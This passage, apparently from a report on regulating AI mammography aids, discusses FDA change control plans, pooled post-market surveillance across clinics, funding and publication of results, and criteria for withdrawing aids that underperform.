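Manufacturers also change the software deliberately. The FDA's record for ImageChecker lists 26 supplements to the original approval, some for software and others for matters such as labelling. Manufacturers can avoid some such applications with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make and how they will test the results. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make changes that fit the plan without applying again.

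FDA (2025), the clearance of the mammography software MammoScreen 4, includes such a plan. The plan covers only support for more imaging machines, and the manufacturer must still report adverse events. The test supporting the clearance shows why updates can be hard to judge. It used images from 1,475 women, each examined on two Hologic machines. MammoScreen 4 had an AUC of 0.894 on the newer machine, and MammoScreen 2 had one of 0.867 on the older machine. Because both the software and the machine had changed, this comparison cannot show whether MammoScreen 4 was less accurate on the newer machine than it would have been on the older one.

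Plans like this one are a reasonable way to avoid the delay of separate reviews if the changes are limited and the tests are strict. But they create more work for anyone monitoring the aid. A clinic that does not know when the software was updated may average the results of a good version with those of a bad one, or blame its radiologists for the effects of the update.

### Pooling results between clinics

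About 100 clinics like the one in the example would together see 5,000 cancers a year, enough to detect the two-point fall in sensitivity with a year of data from each period. They would then have to wait at least another year for missed cancers to appear, and link their records to a cancer registry, as the American surveillance consortium did for CAD.

Frequent updates make this harder. During the 20 months of the German PRAIM study, three updates changed the AI models in Vara's software, so each set of models was in use for an average of five months. About 225 clinics would have to use the same product to see 4,700 cancers with one set in that time. Registries can combine versions, but the combined result may hide a version that performs poorly. A sensible compromise is to monitor each version for large changes in recalls and flags, and to combine versions when assessing missed cancers.

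A registry for AI tools can also compare the software's output with the radiologist's report. This is much quicker than waiting for diagnoses, and a sudden fall in agreement is a good reason to investigate. But agreement does not show that either the software or the radiologist is right. If radiologists see the output before they write the report and follow it without thinking, agreement will be perfect even when the software is wrong. Registries therefore need to record whether the radiologist had already seen the output, and to include some cases read without the aid.

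*Prospective post-marketing surveillance of AI for breast cancer screening in clinical practice* (Byng, 2022) describes an early attempt at pooled monitoring with software from Vara. Over nine months in 2020 and 2021, six German screening units supplied routine data on recalls and cancers found at screening. The analysis compared examinations read with and without the software in groups of similar age and breast density, but adjusted for nothing else.

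Live monitoring of unadjusted rates may not be enough, as PRAIM later showed. Radiologists there chose which examinations to read with AI. Recalls were 16% higher with AI before adjustment for differences between the two groups, but slightly lower afterward. A monitor using the unadjusted rates could have raised an alarm about harmless software or reassured clinics about harmful software.

### Who pays and who sees the results

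Hologic's manual assigned monitoring to clinics, but Medicare did not require it as a condition of the CAD fee. A clinic can count its recalls at almost no cost, but it gains little from helping to pay for a national study, because other clinics can use the results for free. The manufacturer has the money and access to the software's logs, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result.

Insurers are in the best position to pay for follow-up, because they would stop wasting money. Radiologists used CAD on 4.3 million Medicare screening mammograms in 2008. If Medicare had set aside one dollar of the fee for each, it could have enrolled 86,000 women a year and traced them in a cancer registry, at $50 per woman. That is nearly three times the number of CAD mammograms in Fenton's 2007 study.

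Completing a study is not enough if its results stay unpublished. The FDA had ImageChecker's results while hundreds of clinics were deciding whether to buy the product, and the results might have helped those clinics if R2 or the agency had made them public. Brown and colleagues found that even people inside the agency could hardly learn a study's status unless they knew the product well, and recommended that the FDA publish progress reports. The agency now reports progress in a public database, described in FDA's *Post-Approval Studies Program*, that can include interim and final results. The FDA's list marks many of the studies as delayed.

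Data on individual readers need more protection. Any lawyer suing over a missed cancer would want a log of the marks the radiologist dismissed, and radiologists who feared that use might follow every mark or refuse to take part. A registry could publish results for each product and version, give clinics their own figures in confidence and keep readers' names out of both. Manufacturers may object to comparisons between products, especially where the clinics differ, but buyers need them to judge which products are good.

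### Deciding when to stop

The people who monitor an aid should decide in advance which result would make them stop using it. Otherwise chance alone will produce frequent alarms. A clinic with a true recall rate of 10.1% could easily record anything from 8% to 12% in a single month. If it tests for a change every month and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, its risk of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%. The clinic could require stronger evidence at each check, or respond to the first alarm by switching the aid off for a random half of its examinations to see whether the difference persists.

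A clinic should act sooner on a rise in false alarms than on a lack of benefit, because it can measure the rise sooner and reverse it by turning the software off. It might suspend the aid if the recalls the aid adds yield far fewer cancers per recall than ordinary recalls do. A regulator needs stronger grounds, since withdrawing a product also takes it from clinics that use it well.

Regulators have been reluctant to withdraw approvals, even when the evidence never arrived. The FDA stated in its approval letters of 1998 to 2000 that an approval would become invalid if the company failed to meet the conditions. According to Brown and colleagues, the agency had never revoked an approval for that reason. Its reviewers mentioned six regulatory actions that resulted from the 45 studies: the four labelling changes, a safety advisory and a temporary measure over the integrity of a company's data.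 The FDA still describes a missed requirement as possible grounds for withdrawal.

The hardest case is an aid that seems harmless but has not been shown to help. Even a large study cannot prove that the benefit is zero, so somebody has to choose the smallest benefit that would justify the cost. If Medicare had required CAD to find at least 20% more cancers, Lehman and colleagues' study of 625,000 digital mammograms would have been enough to end payment, but the study would not have settled the question if the minimum had been 10%. Congress set no minimum when it ordered Medicare to pay for CAD.
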